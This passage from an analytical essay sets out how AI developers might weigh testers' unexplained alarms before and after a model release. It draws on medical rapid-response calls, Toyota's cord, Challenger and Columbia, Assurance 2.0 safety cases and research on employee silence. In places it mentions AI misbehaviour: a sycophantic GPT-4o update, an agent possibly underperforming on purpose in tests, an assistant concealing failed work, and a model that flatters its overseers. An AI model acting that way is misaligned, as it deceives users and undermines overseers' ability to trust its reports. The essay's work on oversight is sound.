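
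When nurses called only because they were worried, 40% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when they called only because of abnormal vital signs and 37% when they called for both reasons. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses may call earlier, when treatment on the ward can still prevent a transfer. These patients may also have been less ill. A statistical adjustment still linked calls based on worry alone to fewer transfers, but it included drugs, tests and procedures that followed the call, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Gentil and colleagues say their one-hospital study cannot establish cause.

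It does show that worry-only calls were often serious, since two in five of these patients needed intensive care. A nurse's worry brought the same team as an abnormal reading would have, but any decision to move the patient to intensive care came after the team had assessed them.

### Toyota's cord

Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they notice a problem. The line usually keeps moving after a pull, although people often describe the pull as stopping it (Lean Blog, 2026). The pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, and a team leader comes to help. The line continues to the next fixed position, the end of a work cycle, which may be 5 to 30 seconds away, and stops there only if the problem remains. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota delays the stop to give the supervisor time to solve the problem and to ensure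 that, if the line does stop, every workstation has finished the same stage of its work.

A worker can therefore ask for help with almost no disruption, but an unsolved problem stops the line unless someone acts to keep it running.

Counts of how often workers pull the cord vary widely. Lean Blog (2007) quotes a report of 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. Gemba Academy's *Lean Manufacturing*, citing Toyota's virtual tour, puts the Kentucky plant at 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles. The two Toyota figures may come from different years or count different things. A line there produces a vehicle every 55 seconds, so a one-minute stop loses the plant about one vehicle. If each of 5,000 pulls stopped a line for even ten seconds, the plant would lose almost 14 hours of line time a day. Most pulls must therefore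 stop the line only briefly or not at all.

Even the lower Toyota figure is a thousand times Ford's. The report blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. According to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), workers still recognise the pressure to keep a line moving, though companies now talk very differently about quality. A year without alarms at an AI company could similarly mean either that its models were sound or that its testers had learned not to object.

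### Stop-work authority and go-arounds

On many construction sites and oil installations, any worker who sees a job that looks unsafe can stop it until a supervisor has checked it. Companies rarely publish how often workers use this *stop-work authority*. Depending on the job, stopping can mean losing a few minutes' work on a ladder or an expensive delay on a drilling rig.

Pilots can break off a landing, climb away and try again, which is called a *go-around*. It usually takes a few minutes and some extra fuel, although it also carries risks. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for going around. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews went around on only about 3% of approaches that failed the standard criteria for a stable approach.

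These pilots had permission, written criteria and a fairly easy alternative, but they still nearly always continued. A tester will find it harder to object when she has only a feeling and hundreds of colleagues are waiting for a launch a few days away. A company can make objecting easier by setting a rule in advance for what her alarm halts, so that she doesn't have to decide.

### A ladder of halts

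Such a rule can require stronger alarms for costlier steps. Suppose a serious fault in a release would do $50 million of harm if the company did nothing. The table uses invented costs for four steps. The minimum chance of a fault that justifies each step is its extra cost divided by the extra harm it prevents. A review is compared with doing nothing, a hold or a switched-off capability with a review alone, and a full rollback with switching off one capability.

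| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if there is a fault | Chance of a fault that justifies it | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review while deployment continues | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% | Any |
| Launch held for five days, or rollout frozen at 1% of users | $1 million | $25 million | 6% | 7 |
| One capability or access route switched off after release | $3 million | $25 million | 20% | 24 |
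| Full rollback after release | $15 million | $45 million | 60% | 150 |

Any alarm, even from a newcomer with no record, justifies an independent review. The review takes a few people some days of work and leaves nothing to undo. The reviewer should come from outside the launch team, start with the sessions that made the overseer uneasy, and report the findings to her. An interim evaluation of Martha's Rule, summarised in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), found that hospitals needed to communicate better with patients about what they had done after a call. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026) shows why the reviewer should be an outsider. The government extended the scheme to maternity wards after a review of one hospital trust found that staff had ignored women's concerns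 and that senior clinicians had silenced junior colleagues.

An alarm justifies holding an unreleased model only if it comes from an overseer with a track record. An alarm from the tester in the earlier example, whose likelihood ratio is 20, raises the probability of a fault from 1% to 17%, well above the 6% needed for a hold. If a second overseer examines the same material and does not object, the probability falls to 11%, which is still high enough. The company can end the hold at any time and launch the next day.

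If the release has already reached a small share of users, the company can freeze it there. A freeze delays the release for nearly all users, much as a hold does, and is just as easy to end. It also produces evidence from real use, so it suits a fault such as flattery, which appears in ordinary conversations and rarely does irreversible harm in any one of them. It is a poor choice for an agent that might delete people's records, because even 1% of a product's 500 million users is five million people.

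Switching off a capability might mean stopping an agent from making payments, or blocking outside programs from connecting to the model while people can still chat with it. Engineers can restore the function quickly, but customers may miss deadlines in the meantime. The 17% chance of a fault after the tester's alarm is slightly too low to justify this step, partly because an unexplained alarm may not show which capability to switch off. If all the sessions that troubled her involved changes to files, engineers could make the agent's access to files read-only. If this targeted change prevented $40 million of harm instead of $25 million, a 10% chance of a fault would justify it, so her alarm would be enough. An overseer who cannot say what is wrong can therefore still make a cheaper halt possible by saying what the agent was doing when she felt uneasy.

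A single alarm needs a likelihood ratio of about 150 to justify a full rollback, higher than any of the medical studies found for a doctor's or nurse's alarm. Two independent alarms with a ratio of 20 each are also enough, because together they raise the chance of a fault to 80%. Before a rollback, engineers should check that the earlier version does not have the same fault, since the GPT-4o rollback restored a version that was also sycophantic.

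If the fault could do ten times as much harm and each step prevented ten times as much, every threshold would fall to a tenth of its value. A 6% chance of a fault would then justify even a full rollback, so one tester's alarm would be enough.

### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

In the example, the same alarm justifies a hold the day before launch but neither of the stronger steps the day after. A halt before launch is less disruptive because people who have never used a model have not arranged their work around it. A company should therefore give testers a near-final version early enough that it can act on their alarms before launch.

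When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with almost no notice, for product reasons and not because of an alarm. Some users complained that their working methods no longer functioned, and others that they had lost something like a companion. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake. The complaints show that users lost something they valued, but they give no reliable estimate of how much, because they came from the people who minded most. Everyone affected also had access to the new model. Users could lose much more in a safety withdrawal with no replacement.

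A company can make a halt less disruptive by keeping the previous version ready to run and rehearsing the switch before any alarm. It can also tell customers which functions it might disable at short notice, so that they don't rely on those functions for urgent work.

A five-day review is riskier after a model's release than before it, because a faulty model in use may harm people every day. If the alarm is too weak to justify a rollback, the company can still stop adding new users while it investigates. This keeps the service running for existing users and limits how many people any fault reaches.

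### How long a halt should last

If a hold has no time limit, one tester's unease could cancel a product because nobody was willing to overrule her. Automatic expiry prevents this by ending the hold after a fixed number of days unless somebody extends it. But it also lets a launch team wait out the alarm without looking for a fault.

The right length for a pause depends on how fast engineers can find a fault without being told what it is. Suppose they find 5% of planted faults within a day and 50% within five days. If they search for one day after the tester's alarm and find nothing, the chance of a fault falls only from 17% to 16%, so the company would launch a day late with almost the same risk. After five days of finding nothing, the chance falls to 9%. A pause of a day or two would also have been too short to find Anthropic's Claude Code bug. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for internal alerts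 has more effect than its length suggests, because the default is a pause.

In the example, the chance of a fault is still 9% after a five-day search finds nothing. That is above the 6% needed for a hold, so the company should extend the hold once. If a second search also finds nothing, the chance falls to 5% and the company should launch. This assumes that the second search is as likely to find a fault as the first, which is true only if engineers look somewhere new. If they plan to repeat the same tests, the company has little reason to extend the hold, even at 9%.

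Whoever asks for an extension should therefore have to state what the next search will examine that the last one did not, but should not have to explain the original alarm. A new objection from an independent overseer or an unexpected difference between the old and new versions is also a good reason to extend. If the tester who raised the alarm only repeats that she is uneasy, she adds little evidence. Neither she nor the manager responsible for the launch date should decide on the extension, because each has already taken a position.

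The time limit should start only when reviewers have the model, the logs and the sessions the tester marked. If nobody has searched after five days, the chance of a fault is still 17%, so the hold should not expire. A hold on a release that the company cannot take back, such as publishing a model's weights, should last until somebody decides to end it, just as Toyota's line stops unless somebody solves the problem. An update that engineers can withdraw within an hour can safely go ahead when its hold expires.

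A company will find it hard to tell from its own record whether its holds have become a formality. Even reviewers who search properly will find a fault in only about 8% of the five-day holds that follow this tester's alarms. There is about a one-in-six chance that they would find nothing in twenty such holds in a row, and she raises only 24 alarms in 1,000 releases. A quicker check is to give reviewers a release with a planted fault and an alarm that looks real, and see whether they find the fault before the hold expires.

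## Entering the alarm in the safety case and clearing it

When a hold runs out, somebody has to decide whether the alarm still blocks deployment and write down why. Clearing the alarm means deciding that it no longer does. A company that justifies its deployments with safety cases needs a place in the safety case for the alarm and a rule for clearing it.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence, such as a test result. One published template includes the claim that if someone uses the model for a new type of attack, the developer will detect this and take the model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another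 five, and engineers switch off the model within one more.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter version of this practice called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) limits a case to five kinds of building block and calls for mainly deductive reasoning, in which the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. The case also includes *side claims*, which state why a step in the argument holds. In the example, one might be that only these three stages can cause a delay. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that confidence in such a case depends on the positive argument, the challenges to it and the doubts that remain.

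These challenges are called defeaters. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as an attack that monitoring took three days to detect. An *undercutting* defeater only weakens the support for a claim. For example, a company's successful rehearsal of its emergency shutdown is poor evidence if the company might not follow the same protocol in a real emergency.

Barrett and colleagues, whose 2025 paper included the panel of language models, write that while a defeater is open, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one. Those claims stay unsupported until investigators refute the defeater, even if they can't tell whether it is right. An unexplained alarm is very hard to refute, so a company that entered one as an ordinary defeater could unintentionally give the tester a permanent veto.

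If nobody can eliminate a defeater, Assurance 2.0 allows it to be recorded as a *residual doubt*. Somebody must then assess the likelihood and severity of the harm and explicitly accept the risk. Barrett and colleagues found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making this assessment. For a doubt about monitoring for new types of attack, they could not see how anyone would estimate the harm from an attack that nobody had yet imagined. They suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover. An unexplained alarm poses the same difficulty, so a company that accepts one as a residual doubt should at least keep the previous version ready to restore.

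### Where the alarm belongs

When a tester says that a model feels wrong, her alarm bears on the safety case's side claims about completeness. It does not contradict a test result or show that a test was irrelevant. But authors who divide a risk into parts assume that they have listed all the parts that matter. If she is right and every listed claim is true, something is missing from the list.

Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had written a safety case for its April 2025 update, with claims about dangerous knowledge, malicious users and performance on standard tasks, and a side claim that these covered every serious way the update could harm users. The testers' unease would have counted against the side claim rather than any of the test results. The side claim would have been false, because no deployment evaluation measured sycophancy.

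The company should therefore attach an alarm first to the highest completeness claim in the safety case, then move it to lower claims as the overseer narrows down what troubled her. If all the sessions that troubled her involved changes to files, the company can attach the alarm to the claim that the case lists every risk of file access.

An alarm can give a reason to hold a particular release, even though the completeness of a safety case is always in doubt. If a tester objects to 40% of faulty releases and only 2% of sound ones, their alarm helps distinguish between the two. General doubts about completeness apply equally to every release, so they give no reason to hold one and launch another. In a trial safety case for a coding agent, for example, reviewers raised such a doubt about the side claim that all residual risks had been identified. They objected that using the agent might change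 employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, and concluded that no further evidence or argument could settle this.

### What an unlocated doubt does to confidence

Barrett and colleagues calculated how doubts combine in the seven-day example. The argument has seven components, which are three pieces of evidence, a side claim for each, and a side claim that the three stages together are enough. If the components are independent and all must hold, confidence in the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. For that product to reach 95% with equal probabilities, each component must have a probability of about 99.3%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A more cautious method adds the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities. It gives almost the same answer, since a total doubt of 5% allows about 0.7% for each component.

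Less favourable numbers give much lower confidence in the conclusion. In an illustration that put the three pieces of evidence at 60%, 90% and 80%, the first method gave a confidence of 20% and the second gave zero.

Suppose all seven components reach 99.3%, and the tester with a likelihood ratio of 20 then raises an alarm, which puts the chance of a serious fault at 17%. If the company enters this as an eighth component, a completeness claim with a probability of 83%, overall confidence falls from 95% to 79%. Engineers can't restore confidence to 95% by improving the other seven, because even if they proved all of them beyond doubt, it would be only 83%. If the doubt were about a specific claim, they could test that claim better or remove the function it concerns.

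For eight equally strong components to reach 95% together, each would need 99.4%. To get back to 99.4% after the alarm, engineers would have to make five searches in a row, each able to find half of any remaining faults, and find nothing. A company that demanded this would rarely clear an alarm from a good tester. It would also have missed its own standard before the alarm, since a 1% base rate of serious faults already exceeds the 0.6% doubt allowed for each component.

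These figures are probably too pessimistic. Some of the 17% may concern faults that the seven components already cover, and so be counted twice. Barrett and colleagues also point out that separate arguments for the same claim could support it better than a single chain would. On the other hand, their example is a small fragment of a much larger case, and they report that Bloomfield and Rushby think reliable absolute figures may often be unattainable. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which doubt matters most than as a threshold for launching.

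### From unease to a defeater

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) give the most direct guidance on what to do with a feeling of alarm, in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worry that tight schedules and AI-written documents will produce safety cases that look convincing but that nobody understands. They therefore want whoever decides on a deployment to write a *Personal Understanding Statement*, a small assurance case that she understands enough to decide. In it she lists what she does not understand and says whether the decision depends on it.

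She also records any unease about the case as a whole, and this starts a search for what the paper calls *pathological coherence*. A case can fit together well because its authors left out whatever did not fit. The paper provides questions for the search:

- Have the authors excluded awkward facts?
- Do they admit doubts in one place and neutralise them elsewhere?
- Have they taken other explanations seriously?
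- Does the case hold together only because they drew the boundary of the system too narrowly?
- Have they represented experts who disagree, or smoothed their views away?
- Does the case absorb anomalies too easily?

After the investigation, the decision-maker records the unease in the safety case, as a defeater if it remains or as resolved if it doesn't, so that the safety case shows someone dealt with it.

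Two of these questions would have been useful at OpenAI in April 2025, though it is easy to pick the right questions in hindsight. The one about dissenting experts would have led directly to the testers, and the one about excluded facts might have led to the missing evaluation.

It also matters who does the searching. In their earlier paper, Barrett and colleagues compare people who write a safety case to defence lawyers, who argue for one side and need an opponent. They recommend challenges from within the team, then from experts elsewhere in the company, and finally from outsiders. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

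### Warranted deference

A decision-maker can't personally check every part of a large safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish *direct grasp*, where she can reconstruct and defend a part herself, from *warranted deference*, where she can't do this but understands the part's role and has defensible grounds to trust the people who produced it. She must label each part as one or the other and state her grounds whenever she defers.

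The idea fits unexplained alarms fairly well. A manager who halts a launch because of a tester's feeling is deferring to a judgement she cannot reconstruct. The tester's logged record can give the manager grounds to defer, and the manager can understand the alarm's role, which is to cast doubt on the case's completeness. But the paper is about deference to people who understand their part of the case. A tester with an unexplained alarm does not understand what is wrong, so the manager is trusting the tester's accuracy, not her understanding. An engineer without a record could still answer questions about her work, but the tester cannot explain her alarm, so her record is essential.

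Deference can also form a chain in which nobody has good grounds. In the paper's example, a chief executive defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. It remains an open question how the chief executive could show that this deference is justified.

### What the trials tested

In the main trial, four people playing domain experts and decision-makers spent 12 weeks on the case of a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that they could not justify deploying the agent as first proposed, and asked instead whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls. The other trial only sketched how the method would apply to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

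Three of the four RobotCorp statements record unease. One participant was wary because the argument looked complete, with five controls that each closed a different gap. Another thought the case relied too much on people in the workplace following the rules, and worried that the agent might deliberately underperform in tests. The third feared an endless series of similar decisions if nobody could evaluate AI tools properly. All three could say what bothered them, so the trial included no unexplained alarm.

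None of these entries records a search, a promotion to defeater or a resulting resolution. The team wrote only "None identified" in its analysis of pathological coherence, although the first participant's worry came close to describing it. The participants also designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding, such as finding an error that an expert had planted in the safety case, but nobody took them. The trials show that people will write down their unease when a form prompts them to. They provide no evidence that following up on that unease finds faults. A company could test this by planting omissions in some safety cases and comparing how often uneasy and untroubled readers find them.

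### Somebody else's unease

The rule concerns a decision-maker's unease about a document, whereas a tester is uneasy about a model and may never have read the safety case. Searching the document for suppressed facts is still worthwhile, but the model can be faulty even if the safety case is entirely honest, so engineers also have to examine the model for faults, starting with the sessions that troubled her.

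Only the tester should be able to report that her unease has dissolved. A decision-maker can't check the tester's feelings the way she can check her own, and she may badly want the unease to be gone. The company can still clear the alarm if the remaining risk is low enough, but it should then record that it launched despite the tester's unease.

Even the tester's own report that she is no longer worried needs checking, because she may have stopped worrying out of fatigue or because everyone else seemed calm. A company can test how informative such reports are by planting faults and asking testers after each review whether they are still uneasy. Suppose their unease goes away in 60% of false alarms and 20% of correct ones. Its disappearance then cuts the odds of a fault to a third of what they were. If unease goes away equally often in both, its disappearance is not evidence either way.

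For monitor models, only an unexplained rise in the flag rate should get its own defeater in the safety case. The monitor in the earlier example raises about 5,090 flags on a normal day, so no safety case could hold a defeater for every surviving doubt.

The first half of the rule therefore carries over well, so an alarm should start a directed search and the company should record the result. The second half should change so that, if a thorough search finds nothing, the company treats any remaining unease as a residual doubt with a stated probability. If the unease stays an open defeater, the top claim stays unsupported however small the doubt becomes.

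### Who has to prove what

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would respond too slowly in the cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C).

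The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reproduces their testimony. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen jet-black grease between the O-rings after the 53°F flight, a sign that hot gas had passed the first seal. Someone replied that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't because he had no data. He could still explain his alarm by describing the mechanism and the physical evidence. Like the concern OpenAI's testers reportedly discussed, his alarm came with reasons but no measurement.

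NASA's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after discussing it privately for about half an hour. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", but Thiokol could not. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

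Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so engineers who claimed to prove that all of them would fail would have been wrong. They could at best have shown that the risk was too high, which is a much weaker claim and the only one that matters to a launch decision.

The statements about having to prove the launch unsafe come from Boisjoly and Lund. The commission's own finding on the burden of proof concerns a different warning, from Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Rockwell worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the orbiter, and told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. The commission concluded that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe". It also found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and determined that the ice did not cause the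 accident. The same launch therefore had a warning that proved right and one that did not, though people mainly remember the first. A tester can avoid Rockwell's ambiguity by stating whether she wants a hold, even if she cannot say why.

Seventeen years later, insulating foam struck the left wing of *Columbia* during launch. Engineers wanted images of the wing in orbit to estimate the damage, and staff at NASA and one of its contractors made three separate requests for them. Managers believed that foam could not seriously harm the shuttle, and nobody took the images. The orbiter broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The engineers would have needed the images to prove there was a danger, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that they had to prove it before managers would act to obtain images. The report called this "a reversal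 of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe".

NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice. A right to raise an alarm achieves little if whoever raises it must prove the danger before anyone investigates. An overseer should therefore never have to prove anything to get an investigation.

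To clear an unexplained alarm, the launch team should have to show that the remaining chance of a fault is below the threshold the company set in advance, which was 6% for a hold in the earlier example. Requiring proof that no fault exists would be unreasonable, because the team could then never clear the alarm. Rockwell couldn't give such an assurance about the ice, and no AI company can give one about a model.

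### The arithmetic of clearing

If the chance of a fault is *p* and engineers make a search that would find a share *d* of faults, the chance after they find nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

In the earlier example, a five-day search that found nothing left a 9% chance that the release was faulty. Of the tester's 24 alarms, 4 are right, and a search that finds half of all faults finds 2 of those 4. The search finds nothing for the other 22 alarms, but 2 of those releases are still faulty, and 2 in 22 is about 9%.

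| Share of faults the search would find | Chance of a fault if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 68% | 6% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 95% | 1% |

A single search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a fault after this tester's alarm to the 6% threshold only if the search would catch at least about two-thirds of faults. If engineers guess that share instead of measuring it with planted faults, and put it at 80% when it is 10%, they will record a 4% chance of a fault when the chance is 15%.

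Engineers can also clear an alarm by using blind comparisons to find its cause. Suppose they suspect that a chatbot's new greeting bothers the tester. If, over several trials, she objects only to copies with the new greeting, and the greeting is harmless, her alarm is no longer evidence of a serious fault. The chance of a serious fault then returns to roughly the 1% base rate. Without identifying the cause, engineers would need a search able to find 95% of faults to bring the chance that low.

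Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should just restore the original confidence in a safety case or increase it. For an alarm, this depends on what the engineers did. Explaining the alarm only removes the doubt it added, but a good search for faults also provides evidence about faults unrelated to the alarm, so it can leave the company more confident than it was before the tester objected.

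### What the record should contain

An entry for the coding assistant from the earlier example, whose tester became uneasy after failed tests, might look like this:

> On 3 March, before any discussion, one tester raised an alarm and marked three sessions, all after a failed test. The likelihood ratio on similar faults is 20, and the chance of a serious fault is 17%. The alarm casts doubt on our claim that our list of ways the assistant could misreport its work is complete. In a first five-day search, we ran 50 tasks with failing tests on the old and new versions. Reviewers from another team, who find half of planted faults in this time, found no difference. This lowered the chance of a serious fault to 9%, and we extended the hold. A second five-day search covered long sessions and changes to the training data, which the first had not, and found nothing. This lowered the chance to 5%. The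 tester has read both reports and is still uneasy. The remaining chance is below the 6% threshold, so we will launch, and the head of deployment accepts the remaining risk. We will reopen the alarm if users report concealed failures or a second overseer objects, and we will keep the previous version ready for 60 days.

The first line has to be the original entry, so that nobody can soften the alarm afterwards. The account of each search lets a later reader check whether the second search was really new, and the tester's view shows that the company overruled her instead of persuading her. If the fault appears in June, the company can find out whether the search was poor, the estimate was wrong or it took a reasonable risk that turned out badly. The conditions for reopening matter because, at a 5% chance, about one in 20 such launches will have a serious fault.

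A record like this can still become a formality, since an AI system could write a fluent one in seconds. That danger led Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues to propose their method. Whoever signs the entry should be able to explain, without reading from it, what the reviewers searched and what they could have missed.

### Can a good feeling clear an alarm?

If a tester's unexplained feeling can stop a launch, it may seem fair to let another person's feeling restart it. The best-known person to dismiss an alarm on instinct is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had set off the warnings.

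Petrov later spoke of a gut feeling, but he also gave reasons. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had not been certain. An attack of five missiles was so improbable beforehand that an alarm from even a fairly good detector would probably have been false. His judgement can therefore be defended by ordinary base-rate reasoning, and it isn't a clear example of an unexplained feeling.

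The Petrov case is also a poor model for clearing an alarm about an AI system. Petrov made an irreversible nuclear counterattack less likely by dismissing the warning, whereas a manager who dismisses a tester's alarm allows the launch to go ahead. In an AI company, the tester who says to wait when the measurements support launching most resembles Petrov.

Reassurance can still be evidence. The doctors in Riga were 8.8 times as likely to feel that a child would be fine when the child had no serious infection. A tester whose reassurance was that reliable would reduce a 17% chance of a fault to about 2%, which is low enough to end a hold. With the Spanish doctors' ratio of 1.9, the chance would fall only to 10%. A company would have to measure the ratio on models that another overseer had already objected to, since it wants to use reassurance in those cases.

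Few testers are likely to have such a record, and reassurance is probably less reliable for AI systems than for children with a fever. A tester may not feel uneasy about a fault that is hidden from her, and a model trained to win approval may be especially good at putting her at ease. A feeling that all is well should count towards clearing an alarm only if the overseer who reports it has a measured record of reassurance, has examined the same sessions and has no stake in the launch date. The company should never rely on that feeling alone for a release it cannot take back.

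## Preventing false, strategic and suppressed alarms

A record of past alarms is a good guide only if overseers report what they think. Some may have reasons to fake concern, and many more have reasons to hide it.

### Who gains from a false alarm

Engineers can catch a tester's lie if she gives a reason they can check. If she claims that a coding agent deletes files without permission, they can search its logs. If she says only that the agent feels wrong, they have nothing to check and can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose she honestly objects to 2% of sound releases and reviews 26 releases a year. Even if all 26 are sound, she has almost a 10% chance of raising at least two false alarms, so two doubtful objections in a year are weak evidence that she is lying.

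An employee who thinks the company should not build a product at all could use an alarm to delay it. She may not be lying, because someone who dislikes a product may sincerely feel uneasy whenever she tests it. A rival company could also pay a tester, or plant one, to hold up an important launch. The infiltrator could build a good record by reporting honestly for a year, then raise one false alarm. In the earlier example, that alarm would delay the launch by five days and cost $1 million. The company could tolerate that loss, but it would lose much more if one unexplained alarm could cancel the product.

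Honest overseers may also distort their alarms to avoid blame. Suppose managers assign a tester blame *M* for a miss and *F* for a false alarm. She minimizes her expected blame by objecting whenever the chance of a fault is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If managers never blame her for false alarms, *F* is zero and she is safest objecting to everything, but her colleagues will then learn to ignore her. If they blame her equally for both errors, she is safest objecting only when a fault is more likely than not. In the running example, a release that the tester objects to has only a 17% chance of being faulty, so under equal blame she would be safest never objecting. To match the 6% threshold for a hold, managers must blame her about 16 times as much for a miss as for a false alarm.

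### Why employees keep quiet

Nobody knows how often testers invent alarms, but good evidence shows that employees withhold concerns. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with a superior. Only about half were generally comfortable raising concerns. The most common reason they gave for staying silent was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued.

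The participants were volunteers from part-time MBA classes, and the interviewers asked specifically about occasions when they had kept quiet, so the 85% is not an estimate for AI companies. More than a third had felt unable to discuss a colleague's or boss's performance, and about as many had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked. A tester who objects to a model shortly before launch may seem to be criticising both their colleagues' performance and how the company works.

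An overseer who cannot explain her concern has another reason to stay silent. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used four studies to examine beliefs that lead people to censor themselves at work. According to Agility Visual, one of the five beliefs the paper identified is that employees need solid data or solutions before they speak up. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people sometimes experience this reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A ban on retaliation, such as the one in OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, may therefore do little for a tester who stays silent because she thinks a vague feeling doesn't belong in a launch meeting.

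People also keep quiet when they expect to have no influence. Morrison, See and Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes their research as a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers. Managers can create this feeling without threatening anyone. If they thank a tester for her concern but launch on schedule every time, she will learn that objecting is pointless.

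Some people do have a lot to lose. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *New AIWI Resource* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity, 85% of his family's net worth, when he left OpenAI and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Public criticism by a departing employee is a much bigger step than an internal alarm, but current staff will have noticed his case. Future of Life Institute (2025) knew of no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between that summer and its November review. This is hard to interpret, because successful intimidation would also result in no reports.

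Alarms can also disappear as they move up a hierarchy. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down bad news when reporting to superiors. If three managers in a row each pass on 80% of the concerns they hear, only about half reach the person who decides.

This loss may look like an improvement in a company's records. Suppose the tester in the running example keeps a random half of her alarms to herself. Over 1,000 releases, she will object to two faulty ones instead of four, but she will raise about 10 false alarms instead of 20. The alarms she does raise are as informative as before. If nobody searches the releases she passed for faults, the company will see the drop in false alarms but not the two additional faulty releases she failed to object to.

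### The drug-dog experiment

An overseer's reports can also follow other people's expectations without anyone intending it. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) studied this with 18 certified detection dogs and their handlers. Each team searched four rooms of a church twice, for five minutes at a time (UC Davis Health, 2011). The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three of the scents their dogs could detect, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. In fact, they had put no drugs or explosives in any room. One room had only the paper, one had only decoys (sausage and tennis balls) to attract the dog, one had both in the same place, and one had neither.

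The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them false. Only 21 of the 144 searches had no alerts, according to Erowid's *False Alerts*. The number of alerts did not differ between the four rooms, but their location did. The researchers, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*, say that handlers reported more alerts at the spots marked with paper than at those with hidden sausage and tennis balls. The handlers' beliefs about the scent's location therefore influenced the alerts more than the dogs' own interest did.

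Dog handlers objected strongly to the study. In *Study: Police K-9s Can be Misled by Handlers* (2011), Mark Rispoli, the lawyer for a Californian detection-dog association, called it worthless because the handlers "couldn't possibly win". The handlers could have won by reporting nothing, as they did in 21 searches, but they had good reason to believe the researchers. According to an NPR story republished by WSIU, Lit could not get dog trainers and handlers to cooperate with further research and called the study "a real career-ender".

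Other limits of the experiment matter more. The handlers expected scents in all four rooms, so there was no room they believed was empty to compare against. The experiment therefore shows that belief changed where the alerts occurred, but not how many of the 225 it caused. The researchers also recorded only the handlers' reports. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) point out in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* that nobody directly observed the dogs' behaviour. Handlers may have unintentionally signalled to their dogs or mistaken ordinary sniffing for an alert.

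DeChant and colleagues ran their own experiment with 20 professional teams and 39 amateur ones. Each team searched three areas, the third of which was empty. They told half the handlers that there were exactly two scents and that one area had none, but didn't tell the others how many scents there were. The two groups raised false alerts in the empty area about equally often. However, they also reported similar expectations of finding something there, so this was a weak test of whether handlers' beliefs affect false alerts. False alerts were common, with 40% of the professional teams reporting at least one in the empty area.

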